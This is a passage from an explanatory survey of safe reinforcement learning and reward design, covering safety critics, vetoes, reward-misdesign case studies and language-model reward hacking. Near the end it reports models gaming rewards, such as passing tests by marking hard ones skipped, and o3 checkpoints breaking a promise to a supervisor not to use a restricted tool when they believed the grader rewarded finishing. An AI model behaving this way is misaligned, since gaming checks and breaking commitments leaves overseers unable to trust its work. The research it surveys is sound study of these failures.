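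The discounted sum of costs is a better measure of how long a violation lasts than the worst violation is. With a cost of 1 for each step inside a hazard, the sum is 1 for one step and about 10 for fifty steps. The worst violation is the same in both cases if the robot goes equally deep into the hazard.

Discounting can also make the reachability critic rate a state as safe when it leads to a violation. If the robot is 0.5 m away now but will later be 0.05 m inside the pillar, the target is −0.05 + 0.045 = −0.005, which still counts as safe because it is below zero. Designers therefore need to set the alarm threshold somewhat below zero.

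### Three places for the estimate

| Place | Rule | Effect on a dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Train on reward − λ × danger | The agent takes it if it pays enough |
| Constraint | Maximise return while estimated danger stays below a limit | The policy learns to avoid it, usually on average |
| Veto | Replace the action if its estimated danger exceeds a limit | The agent never carries it out, if the estimate is right |

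In the six-cell grid, the same danger estimate can have different effects. Suppose c = 0.1, so the direct route beats the safe one by 0.071. If a critic estimates the danger of stepping into the pit at 0.3 and λ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.15, which makes the safe route better. If the goal were worth 10 instead of 1, the direct route would lead by 1.61, and the same penalty would be too small to change the choice. A veto does not depend on the size of the goal reward. A limit of 0.2 blocks the step in both cases, and a limit of 0.5 allows it in both.

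A veto works from the first step if the critic is already accurate, whereas a penalty or constraint affects behaviour only as the agent learns from it.

### Intrinsic fear

Once an agent learns to avoid crashes, uneventful moves replace the crash examples in its replay buffer. The neural network then no longer trains on crashes, so its Q-values near them can drift upwards again. A large negative reward for crashing doesn't solve this, because the examples with that reward leave the buffer too.

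Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, added a second network, the fear model, with its own permanent store of dangerous states:

1. After each catastrophe, the algorithm stores the last k states before it as dangerous. It stores states further from any catastrophe as safe.
2. The fear model trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, and learns to give each state a score F between 0 and 1.
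3. The algorithm subtracts λF(s') from the usual Q-learning target.
4. The weight λ rises gradually from 0 to its full value.

Lipton and colleagues describe F as the probability of an imminent catastrophe, but sampling dangerous and safe states equally inflates this estimate. If 1% of all states are dangerous, a state with the average 1% chance of preceding a catastrophe gets a score of about 0.5. The fear model is therefore pessimistic by an amount that nobody chose.

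The penalty can change the optimal policy because, unlike with potential-based shaping, the agent doesn't get it back on leaving a dangerous state. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the original optimal policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, the new optimal policy loses at most λε in average reward per step. At λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the loss is at most 0.05. At λ = 40, which they used in one experiment, the limit reaches 1, the full range of possible rewards, when ε is 0.025.

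The result provides little evidence about tasks where a good route must pass close to danger. On the six-cell grid, the safe route goes through (1,1), which is one move from the pit. Suppose c = 0.5, and F is 1 for the pit and the cells next to it, except the goal, where the episode ends safely. F is 0 for the goal and all other cells. The safe route then returns 0.729 − 0.9λ, which is negative when λ exceeds 0.81. Waiting at (0,1) forever returns 0, so for those values of λ the best policy never reaches the goal.

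A second theorem covers errors in the fear model. The bound on the error rate is 3,200 × (V + log(1/δ))/N, where N is the number of examples, V measures the model's flexibility and δ is the chance that the bound fails. For V = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, a bound of 10% takes about 32 million examples. The theorem also requires examples from the states that the final policy visits, but the examples come from earlier policies, so an appendix adds another error term.

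The first experiment used a game in which a player on a hill earns more reward for standing higher up but falls off if it goes too far. A DQN agent quickly learned to stay back from the edge, but with more training its policy collapsed to always moving towards the edge. Agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs of the game. Sampling old catastrophes more often, without a fear model, did not improve on DQN.

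In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the agents' success depended on how early the fear model predicted danger. With a small k, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failing runs, the model predicted danger only five moves before the pole fell, which was too late to save it. In the successful runs, it often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5 well before that point. Lipton and colleagues then set k to 20, and the agents far outperformed DQN.

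Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher than DQN and lost fewer lives. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, DQN scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved rapidly. In Seaquest, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher than DQN but lost lives about as often. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have been trading lives for points, which is possible because a penalty discourages deaths without ruling them out.

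### A learned veto

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, trained a separate safety agent whose Q-values decide whether the task agent may act. Its reward combines a hand-written distance with a penalty:

- While the system is safe, it earns its distance from the unsafe region, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- On entering the unsafe region at step t, it receives −1/[γᵗ(1 − γ)].

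The penalty grows with time to offset discounting. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a car can no longer avoid a crash 100 steps away. A fixed penalty of 100 is worth only −37 at the start, while the steps before the crash can earn up to 63, so the state can have a positive value even though a crash is certain. The growing penalty is 273 at the time of the crash, which discounts to 100 at the start, so the total is negative however far off the crash is. Safe states always have a positive value, so zero separates them from states where a crash is unavoidable.

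The filter lets the task agent's action through if its safety Q-value is above a threshold. Otherwise it uses the action with the highest safety Q-value. With exact Q-values, predictable dynamics and a threshold of zero, a system that starts in a recoverable state stays in recoverable states. Learned values are inexact, so in practice the designer raises the threshold until the filter is safe. The penalties can also become very large. At γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 gives a reward of about −15,200, which may be difficult for a network to learn.

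Sue and colleagues checked the method on a simple system whose true safe region can be calculated. The region that the critic rated safe at a threshold of zero lay entirely inside the true one. They then simulated a car moving at constant speed, with a forbidden circle between it and its goal. The table gives averages over ten runs. An episode is safe if it lasts its full length without a violation.

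| Method | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Task agent alone | 46.4 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive method | 13.4 | 85.5% |
| Lagrangian method | 2.8 | 100% |
| Large penalty for violations | −2.1 | 100% |
| Safety filter | 7.1 | 100% |

The filter had the highest return of the three methods that had no violations, but its return was about 85% lower than the task agent's alone. A parameter search set its threshold at 67.38, well above the theoretical value of zero. The same filter also kept four other controllers, including one that acted at random, safe in at least 98.8% of episodes, so its veto did not depend on a well-behaved task agent.

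Another test used a real silicone limb that bends when electric current heats its metal coils. Sue and colleagues trained the safety agent in a learned simulator with a typical error of about 15°, half of the 30° limit on bending. The filter kept the real limb within the limit on a preset path, but only with a threshold of 90, which made the filter very conservative.

Sue and colleagues warn that their safety agent can cause deadlock, because it has no information about the task and can swap in an action that leads away from the goal. This can also happen without learned critics. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) use a verified model of possible moves and a safe fallback controller, both supplied in advance. Their veto guarantees safety if the model is right, but they note that a veto applied only at the last moment can leave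 a robot stuck or oscillating at the edge of the safe region. They therefore simulate the agent and the veto together several steps ahead, so that the agent can choose a better safe route. In grid worlds, even a short look-ahead could be enough to find the best safe route.

### Swapping the estimate and moving the penalty

*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) tests which estimate of danger to use and where in the algorithm to use it. The agent uses a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an action. The algorithm generates 32 candidate actions, scores them with a reward critic, and trains the policy to favour those with high scores.

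Their form of reachability predicts how soon the first violation will occur, but not how bad it will be. The target for the estimate V(s) is 1 if a violation occurs now, 0 if the episode ends safely, and γ_cV(s') otherwise. With γ_c = 0.9, a certain violation ten steps away has the same value, 0.35, as a 35% chance of an immediate violation.

The algorithm trains the reward critic on

reward − βλV(s'),

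where β is fixed and λ adjusts to recent episode costs, much as a Lagrangian method's weight does, with a limit of 25. The agent pays this penalty at every step on the way to a violation. For exact estimates of a fixed policy, Simsir and colleagues prove that the discounted total of V is at least the discounted number of future violations. With their settings, it is at most 11 times that number.

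Simsir and colleagues compared their method with five others on ten Safety Gymnasium tasks, with six runs each. It had higher returns and lower costs than all five on the two tasks that involve driving in a circle between walls, and the highest returns on the two goal-reaching tasks. Other methods did better on two of the six running and swimming tasks. They tuned five settings of their method for each task, while one of the competing methods was not tuned for individual tasks.

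The ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, used three tasks. In CarGoal1, a wheeled robot drives to goals among hazards. In PointCircle1, a robot circles between two walls. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner must stay below a speed limit. Simsir and colleagues plot the returns and costs but do not tabulate them, so the table shows only the direction of the differences.

| Version | CarGoal1 | PointCircle1 | HalfCheetah |
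|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability, in the reward | Good return, cost near 25 | Fewest late violations | Lowest cost, reduced peak return |
| Cost critic, in the reward | Lower return, more violations | Similar return, more late violations | Higher cost |
| Current cost only, in the reward | Higher return, cost above 25 | Similar return, more late violations | Higher cost |
| Cost critic, in the action weights | Return collapsed, then partly recovered | Return collapsed for good | Higher return, cost near 25 |

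The comparison between reachability and the ordinary cost critic is the fairest because Simsir and colleagues adjusted β so that both versions had the same average penalty. Reachability was safer on all three tasks. It helped most on CarGoal1, where the robot can detect a hazard ahead and steer around it. The researchers suggest that it helps less on HalfCheetah because speeding continues for many steps, so the summed cost is already a strong signal.

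The version that penalises only the current cost may have been at a disadvantage. On the two driving tasks it had the same β as the reachability version. An accurate first-violation estimate is at least as high on average as the current cost, and usually higher, so the current-cost penalty was probably weaker. The rising λ could have partly offset this.

Moving the penalty from the reward to the action weights also changed how it was computed and how large it could get. The action-weight version scored each candidate by its reward advantage minus λ times its cost advantage, using the ordinary cost critic instead of reachability. Both advantages were limited to between −3 and 3, but λ could reach 10, so the cost term could grow to ten times the size of the reward term and leave the agent with little incentive to do the task. When the penalty was in the reward, it could never exceed 0.05 ×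 10 = 0.5 per step on the driving tasks. The collapse shows that this form of weighting is fragile, but a version with a smaller cap on λ might have done better.

Simsir and colleagues do not treat their estimate as a guarantee of safety. The critic learns from stored experience, so it predicts the danger of a mixture of the agent's current and past policies. They accept this error to keep old examples of violations, since new violations become rare as the agent improves.

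### The need for examples of danger

A safety critic has to learn which states lead to violations, and the most direct evidence is a violation. On the six-cell grid, a critic whose danger estimates start at 0 rates the pit as safe until the agent falls in. If the estimates start at 1 and the critic can veto moves, it blocks every move, and the agent never learns that the upper row is safe.

One option is to let the violations happen in a simulator. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues first trained a safety policy to keep a system safe from many different starting situations. They then froze this policy and its critics while a second agent learned to reach goals. They tested the method on a cart balancing a pole and on a drone, neither of which can avoid danger simply by stopping.

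The critics estimate how many steps the safety policy would need to bring the system back to a calm state, averaging over the worst 10% of predicted outcomes. In the cart task, the safety policy takes over when this estimate exceeds 70 and returns control when the other agent's proposed action would leave the estimate below 30. The reachability critic raises a second alarm when it predicts that the system will come close to failure.

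This second alarm, based on reachability, addresses a weakness in counting steps. The true number of steps jumps from finite to infinite where recovery becomes impossible, but a neural network smooths over such jumps and can make an unrecoverable state look recoverable. The distance to failure changes smoothly, so a network can estimate it more reliably in new states. But when Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues used reachability alone, the results were catastrophic.

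The full method made at most 27 mistakes per run of 500,000 steps with the cart, and at most 7 per run of a million steps with the drone. Some runs had none, while an ordinary goal-reaching agent made hundreds. With the drone, the full method reached almost as many goals as the ordinary agent, though less consistently. With the cart, it reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for the ordinary agent, partly because some goals were near the edge of the track. Setting both of the cart's thresholds to 30 eliminated mistakes in every run, but the cart then reached very few goals.

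These counts exclude all failures during pretraining, which lasted at least 2 million steps. Both phases took place in simulation, so the experiment doesn't test how well the critics would transfer to a real drone.

The results depended heavily on the quality of the pretraining. One of the cart's four safety policies led to no mistakes in three runs, while the worst led to more than 25 in a run. All the cart's mistakes came after the safety policy had taken over, which means the critics had detected the danger too late. In a typical failure, the critics' estimates differed widely beforehand, which suggests they had been trained on few similar states. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose switching to the safety policy earlier when the estimates differ, but they did not test this.

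*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a critic to overestimate the chance of failure and uses it to constrain the policy throughout learning. The paper proves that, with high probability, the chance of failure stays below a limit. The method needs only a record of which episodes ended in failure, not a hand-written safety measure.

Failures still occurred in the experiments even with the allowed estimate set to zero. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* attributes this mainly to neural network errors early in training, which the proof does not fully account for. Limiting the probability of failure also still allows some failures. If each episode has a 0.1% chance of failing, 10,000 episodes will produce ten failures on average. Pessimism makes early exploration safer, but the critic still has to learn from the failures that remain.

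### Asking people about imagined behaviour

People can often recognise danger without having to experience it. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, describe a DeepMind method, ReQueST, that uses this ability to train a reward model before the agent acts. It starts with a model of how the environment responds to actions, which it learns from random movements or safe demonstrations. The method uses this model to generate four kinds of imagined behaviour:

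- behaviour on which several reward models disagree
- behaviour with high predicted reward, which can expose reward hacking
- behaviour with low predicted reward, which is likely to include unsafe states
- behaviour unlike anything the user has already judged

The user gives a reward for each imagined step, and the reward model learns from these rewards. Once the user is satisfied with the reward model, the agent plans its actions using both models. The learned reward covers both the goal and the danger, so it is a replacement reward rather than a separate safety critic.

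The first test was a two-dimensional navigation task with a goal and a trap. The agent started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner, near the trap, during testing. Earlier methods learned from behaviour in the training environment, where the agent soon reached the goal and never came across the trap. Agents trained with these methods crashed in roughly 70% to 90% of test episodes. With enough questions, ReQueST reduced the crash rate to zero. Its agent reached the goal in about 60% to 80% of episodes, so it sometimes avoided the trap without finishing the task.

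In a car-racing game with image input, where the car had to stay on the road, ReQueST reached a reward of nearly 1,700, while the earlier methods stayed below 1,000. The most useful kinds of imagined behaviour varied with the task and the amount of data.

Both experiments used simulated users, who answered according to the true reward. Real people might misjudge an unfamiliar or unrealistic scene. The method also depends on an accurate model of places the agent has not visited. In the navigation task, movement follows the same rules inside the trap as outside it, so the model can simulate the trap correctly. A model trained only on driving on dry roads could easily simulate a car braking normally on ice, and the user would then approve behaviour that is actually dangerous. Leike and Reddy acknowledge that they tested only simple dynamics and that suitable models can be hard to obtain.

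### Critics in unfamiliar states

Recent experiments have tested danger estimates in conditions absent from training. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) tested a safety filter on a simulated vehicle that had to stay within a corridor. The filter's reachability estimate takes the shape of the nearby track boundary and the tyres' grip as inputs. On 11 track shapes absent from training, the vehicle left the corridor in every trial without the filter and in none with it. The filter intervened only 0.1 percentage points more often than one built for the test track, and speeds differed by at most 0.09 m/s.

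The estimate transferred well to new tracks partly because a new track may still consist of familiar bends. Changes in grip are harder to handle because the filter can't infer grip from the track's shape. When given the true grip, the filter prevented every violation on familiar tracks, but a version that assumed the nominal grip allowed some.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) deals with a critic whose model of the environment is wrong. Its filter continually measures the model's recent prediction errors and plans for the worst future consistent with errors of that size. This improved safety over existing methods in simulation and on real hardware. But the filter reacts to errors only after they appear, so it would have little warning if a road suddenly turned to ice. It also offers no formal guarantee.

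A formula can sometimes replace the learned estimate. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) calculates whether a robot could still recover by following a backup plan, given the limits of its motors, and builds this calculation into training. In unfamiliar simulated environments, the method raised success rates by up to 42.4 percentage points over one existing method and up to 61.4 over another. On two real navigation maps, the robot succeeded in 73.3% and 76.7% of trials.

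In the full method, the learning algorithm accounts for exactly how the filter changes each action. When Cinun and Hu replaced this with an approximation that treats actions as unchanged by the filter, success in the most unfamiliar simulated environment fell from 61.4% to 6.2%. An agent trained with a working filter can therefore still perform poorly if training does not account for the filter's corrections.

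## Case reports, audits and practice in language-model training

Unlike controlled experiments, which test rewards that researchers chose for the study, case reports and audits cover rewards that designers wrote for other projects, often without expecting problems.

### A boat that never finished the race

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course but earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for making progress. OpenAI trained an agent on these points, assuming that an agent with a high score would also race well. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored about 20% more on average than human players.

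The failure resembles the bicycle case, with rewards for targets instead of distance. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. In OpenAI's account, though, the score was the agent's whole reward, so it was a replacement reward. A potential based on progress around the course would have removed the reward for looping, but on its own it would have made every route equally good, so the designers would also have needed a reward for finishing.

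The reward for finishing could have been small. If a normal race scored 100 and the loop 120, a finishing bonus of more than 20 would have made the race the better choice, ignoring discounting. But an agent that settled into the loop in the lagoon before finishing a race would not have discovered the bonus.

OpenAI suggested learned alternatives, such as imitating human players, asking people to rate episodes, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. It offered these as research directions and warned that they could also fail. For example, an agent that learned from racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might apply a similarly small penalty where lives are at stake.

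### A hand in front of the camera

Six months later, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reported a failure of a learned reward. In this joint project with DeepMind, a reward model learned from a person's choices between pairs of short clips while the agent trained on the model's predictions. In one success, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour. A reward that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip.

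A robot that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

The reward model may have predicted the evaluators' choices correctly, but the evaluators were wrong, so more choices from the same camera angle would have reinforced the mistake. A rule that used the simulator's coordinates would not have depended on the camera, but a rule based only on the distance from hand to ball could have rewarded the hand for hovering beside the ball.

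Each case shows that a particular failure can happen, and its cause is clear enough to look for elsewhere. Neither shows how often the failure happens, because researchers are more likely to write up a striking failure than a reward that worked as planned. Nor can we use the two cases to rank the two sources, since the tasks differed in almost every other respect. Both failures were also obvious on video, but subtler ones, such as a car learning to pass cyclists slightly too closely, might go unnoticed.

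### An audit of driving rewards

A sample not chosen for its failures gives a better idea of how common failures are. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. These were all the papers of this kind they had found in leading robotics and machine-learning venues when the survey began, plus some from respected driving-research venues. They studied ten of the papers in detail and wrote to the researchers behind them for missing information.

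Eight checks were applied. Failing any of the first five reveals a flaw in the reward, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preferences that conflict with people's | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | All 9 rewards accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager would have |
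| Loopholes that an agent can learn | No blatant ones |
| Missing outcomes | All 10 rewards lacked at least one |
| Outcomes counted twice | No count given |
| Design by trial and error | All 8 papers whose researchers described their process |
| Incomplete description | 9 of 10 papers |

Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, eight clearly used shaping, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed policy invariance. The shaping terms mostly rewarded a style of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. Such terms can discourage good driving, since a penalty for changing lanes, for instance, also applies to a car that is moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

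The second check compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Knox and colleagues assumed that anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions described in enough detail to test gave the crash a higher return.

The third check asks how reliable a car must be before the reward favours driving over staying parked. If p is the break-even chance of completing the trip, then

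return for parking = p × return for success + (1 − p) × return for a crash.

Suppose a completed 10 km trip earns 100, parking earns 0 and a crash halfway earns −50. Driving and parking then have the same expected reward when the probability of success, p, is one third, or one success for every two crashes. The car covers 10 km on the successful trip and 5 km on each of the others, so driving has the higher expected reward as long as the car crashes less than once every 10 km. To raise that threshold to 100,000 km, the designer would have to increase the penalty from 50 to about a million.

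None of the nine rewards required a lower crash rate than the one Knox and colleagues estimated for legally drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest allowed a rate 2,000 times as high. The estimate is rough, since it multiplies the crash rate of all drivers that age by 37, but the gap is far too large for this to change the comparison. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by road standards.

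These figures show how much collision risk is acceptable under the reward functions, not how the trained cars drove. Even with a small penalty, a car will still avoid a collision if it can do so while giving up little other reward. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which was part of training in nearly all the papers.

Designers have a practical reason to use mild penalties. The penalty-tuning experiments showed that an unskilled agent may avoid the task if the penalty is severe. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true level as the agent's driving improves. Designers would still have to decide what the true level is, and few of those in these papers seem to have done so.

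The audit covered only hand-written rewards, so we can't tell from it whether learned ones would have been better. It also isn't evidence against rewarding progress to the destination, which Knox and colleagues list among the things a driving reward may properly include. The more serious fault was that the penalty for a crash was too small compared with the reward for progress.

### Thirty experts and a small grid

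In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched people design reward functions. They recruited 30 participants with experience of reinforcement learning from four American research universities. The group included one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, 5 master's students and 7 advanced undergraduates. Passing an in-depth course was enough to qualify as an "expert", so the term covers a wide range of experience.

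Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for a simple game. The agent moved around a grid of 16 or 36 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim was to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. The reward was four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

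Any of the available algorithms could learn from the plain task reward, but 97% of the participants shaped it anyway. Of them, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed to do the task properly in at least one layout. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite corners.

Most participants (83%) at some point ranked the four conditions from best to worst and assigned rewards to match. One participant assigned a reward of 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy was then to stay at the water and drink forever, because the agent collected this reward at every step. Like the agent in Marklund and colleagues' example, it stayed at an intermediate step instead of going on to the goal. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time.

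Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, meaning tailoring a reward to one algorithm or its settings in a way that makes it work poorly with others. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) overfitted. One participant submitted a reward with which a standard Double DQN agent spent 0.2 steps per episode not hungry, although they had also tried one with which it spent about 28.

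The 68% figure relies on a broad definition of overfitting. A participant counted as overfitting if any reward they had tried and rejected beat their final choice by an average of four steps per episode with at least one of three standard algorithms. The test did not account for which algorithm the participant had chosen, so it does not show that the submitted reward was better with that algorithm.

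Booth and colleagues provide firmer evidence from a larger computer experiment. They trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did the task. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the original and new rankings was only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

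Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. In 30 repeat runs with the same reward, an agent trained with Double DQN spent about 28 steps per episode not hungry, while an agent trained with A2C, which adjusts the policy directly, spent about 3.

The study covers one small game without a distance reward. Still, it is a reason for caution about the earlier comparisons of learning speed, many of which used a single algorithm. A distance reward or learned reward that fails with DDPG may work with another algorithm.

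### Checking answers or scoring them

Companies that train language models by reinforcement learning face a similar choice between fixed rules and learned rewards. The model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and an action adds the next word or the next step of reasoning. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) divides rewards into those based on rules, those from a separate reward model, and those the model assigns to itself.

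For problems with definite answers, a rule can set the reward by comparing the final answer with the correct one or by running the model's program against a set of tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these outcome rewards as easy to obtain and scale, but sparse, since they don't identify the step that caused a success or failure.

The Chinese company DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper's first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required markers. The answer reward was 1 if correct and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*.

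DeepSeek gave two reasons for not using neural reward models here. It had observed that they were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. This is one company's experience, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

Sparse reward worked partly because the model could already solve some problems. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, was 15.6% before this training and 77.9% by the end. For each training question, the algorithm sampled 16 answers and compared each one's reward with the group average. If the model has a 15.6% chance of solving a question, at least one of 16 attempts will be correct about 93% of the time. A robot that starts with random movements rarely has that advantage. When all 16 attempts fail, their answer rewards are equal, so the model learns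 nothing from them about how to solve the question.

DeepSeek used reward models where it had no reliable rule for scoring answers. To train the final DeepSeek-R1, it built one reward model for helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers and another for safety from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. The safety model's score served as the reward on safety prompts, not as a separate constraint or veto, so nothing set a fixed limit on unsafe answers.

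DeepSeek's model sometimes mixed languages in its reasoning, so the company added a hand-written reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance.

A model can also hack rule-based rewards if it can tamper with the check. It can pass a set of software tests, for example, by marking the difficult ones to be skipped. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as hard to hack only when the checker is trustworthy. It warns that learned scores for individual steps can be biased, badly calibrated or hacked, and aims to add them without losing the reliability of the final check.

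### Rewarding progress in reasoning

A step scorer gives a reward for each step of a solution, not just for the final answer. Early versions learned from human labels for each step, which are expensive to collect. Later versions estimate the chance of success automatically, by having a model complete the same partial solution many times and counting how often it gets the right answer.

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reward each step by how much it changes the chance that a separate model, which they call the prover, will complete the solution correctly. If the prover's chance of success is 0.2 at the start and 0.5, 0.4 and 1 after the first, second and third steps, the step rewards are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6, which add up to 0.8. Any other correct solution to the problem also totals 0.8, and any wrong one totals −0.2, however many steps it takes.

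This is an undiscounted difference in a learned potential. Grześ's rule requires the potential to be zero at the end. Here it ends at 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which does no harm as long as an exact check supplies that final value, because the leftover term only increases the reward for being correct. A learned scorer that misjudged finished answers could change which answers were best.

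Setlur and colleagues cite the 1999 theorem as inspiration, but their training method does not keep its guarantee. With ordinary potential-based shaping, the agent would credit each step with its own reward and all the later ones. The prover's intermediate chances would then cancel, so the shaping would on average favour the same steps as the outcome reward alone. Setlur and colleagues instead score each step by

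model's own chance of success + α × change in the prover's chance.

This leaves out the later changes, so it can favour different steps. Suppose one step gives the model a 0.9 chance of success and raises the prover's chance by 0.1, while another gives the model a 0.7 chance and raises the prover's by 0.4. With α = 1, the scores are 1.0 and 1.1, so the method favours the second step, even though it is worse for the model. Setlur and colleagues therefore want a prover that does not disagree too much with the model about which steps help.

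The prover's chance of success also has to differ after good and bad steps. A very weak prover fails whatever the step, and a very strong one succeeds even after a useless step, so in both cases the change in its chance of success is close to zero. If the model acts as its own prover, the result is the same as training on outcomes alone.

Rewarding the prover's chance of success itself worked badly. With strong provers, the trained models only rephrased the question and never solved it. A strong prover can still solve a restated problem, so restating it earned a high score without any progress.

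Setlur and colleagues trained models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Rewarding the change gave more than 7% higher accuracy than outcome rewards alone, and training needed about a sixth as much data to reach the same accuracy. The smallest model was the best prover for both sizes. They measured accuracy by checking final answers, so the gain was not just a higher score from the learned reward.

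This result is compatible with DeepSeek's experience. Setlur and colleagues added a measure of progress to the outcome reward, whereas DeepSeek was deciding whether to trust a neural reward model throughout a much larger training run. Neither tested whether progress scores remain reliable at that scale.

### Models that side with their grader

During training, a grader, which can be a rule or a learned model, scores the model's work. A model that earns high rewards may have learned to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

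Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took the following steps:

1. They made two copies of a model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader prefers one behaviour and the company's leadership prefers the opposite.
3. They trained the other copy on documents with these preferences swapped.
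4. They gave both copies the same task and measured how far their behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference.

Using documents instead of instructions made the model less likely to disbelieve the claims or recognise a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, explains why it needed two opposing sets of documents. With only one set, a model that started to follow the grader's supposed preference might have done so because it assumed that users wanted the same thing.

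They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then could not finish its task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
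|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on style, such as the choice of quotation marks. Their responses to conflicts between other parties changed much less, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

The method also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. When Redwood Research trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, the effect of the grader's supposed preference on one coding habit rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

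The o3 results come from a single training run and do not show how the released model behaves after safety training. The study also did not compare rule-based graders with learned ones, so it provides no evidence that replacing a reward model with a rule would prevent the problem.

Policy invariance would not prevent a model from learning to please the grader instead of sharing its developers' aims, because both kinds of model can be optimal in the training environment. They behave differently only when they believe that the grader and the developers disagree, or that nobody is grading.

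### How far the comparison with distance goes

The distinction between rewarding a good position and rewarding progress applies to both language-model training and navigation. Rewarding a high chance of success led language models to restate the question, much as rewarding a promising state led Marklund and colleagues' agent to stop short of the goal.

A check for a correct answer tests only whether the model has reached the goal, so it corresponds to the sparse task reward rather than to a distance rule. DeepSeek therefore chose a reliable task reward over a learned replacement. That choice provides little evidence about whether a hand-written distance would guide training better than a learned estimate.

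Reasoning problems rarely have an obvious measure of distance to the goal. A program that passes nine of ten tests may need one small correction or a completely new method. Similarity to a reference solution is also a poor measure, because it would penalise a valid proof that takes a different approach. An estimated chance of success can be used instead, but it depends on the solver, whereas the number of cells between a robot and its goal is the same for every robot.

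A language model can't circle back to an earlier state as the boat did, because every word it writes makes the text longer. But if each acceptable step earned a positive reward, the model could keep adding steps that make no progress.
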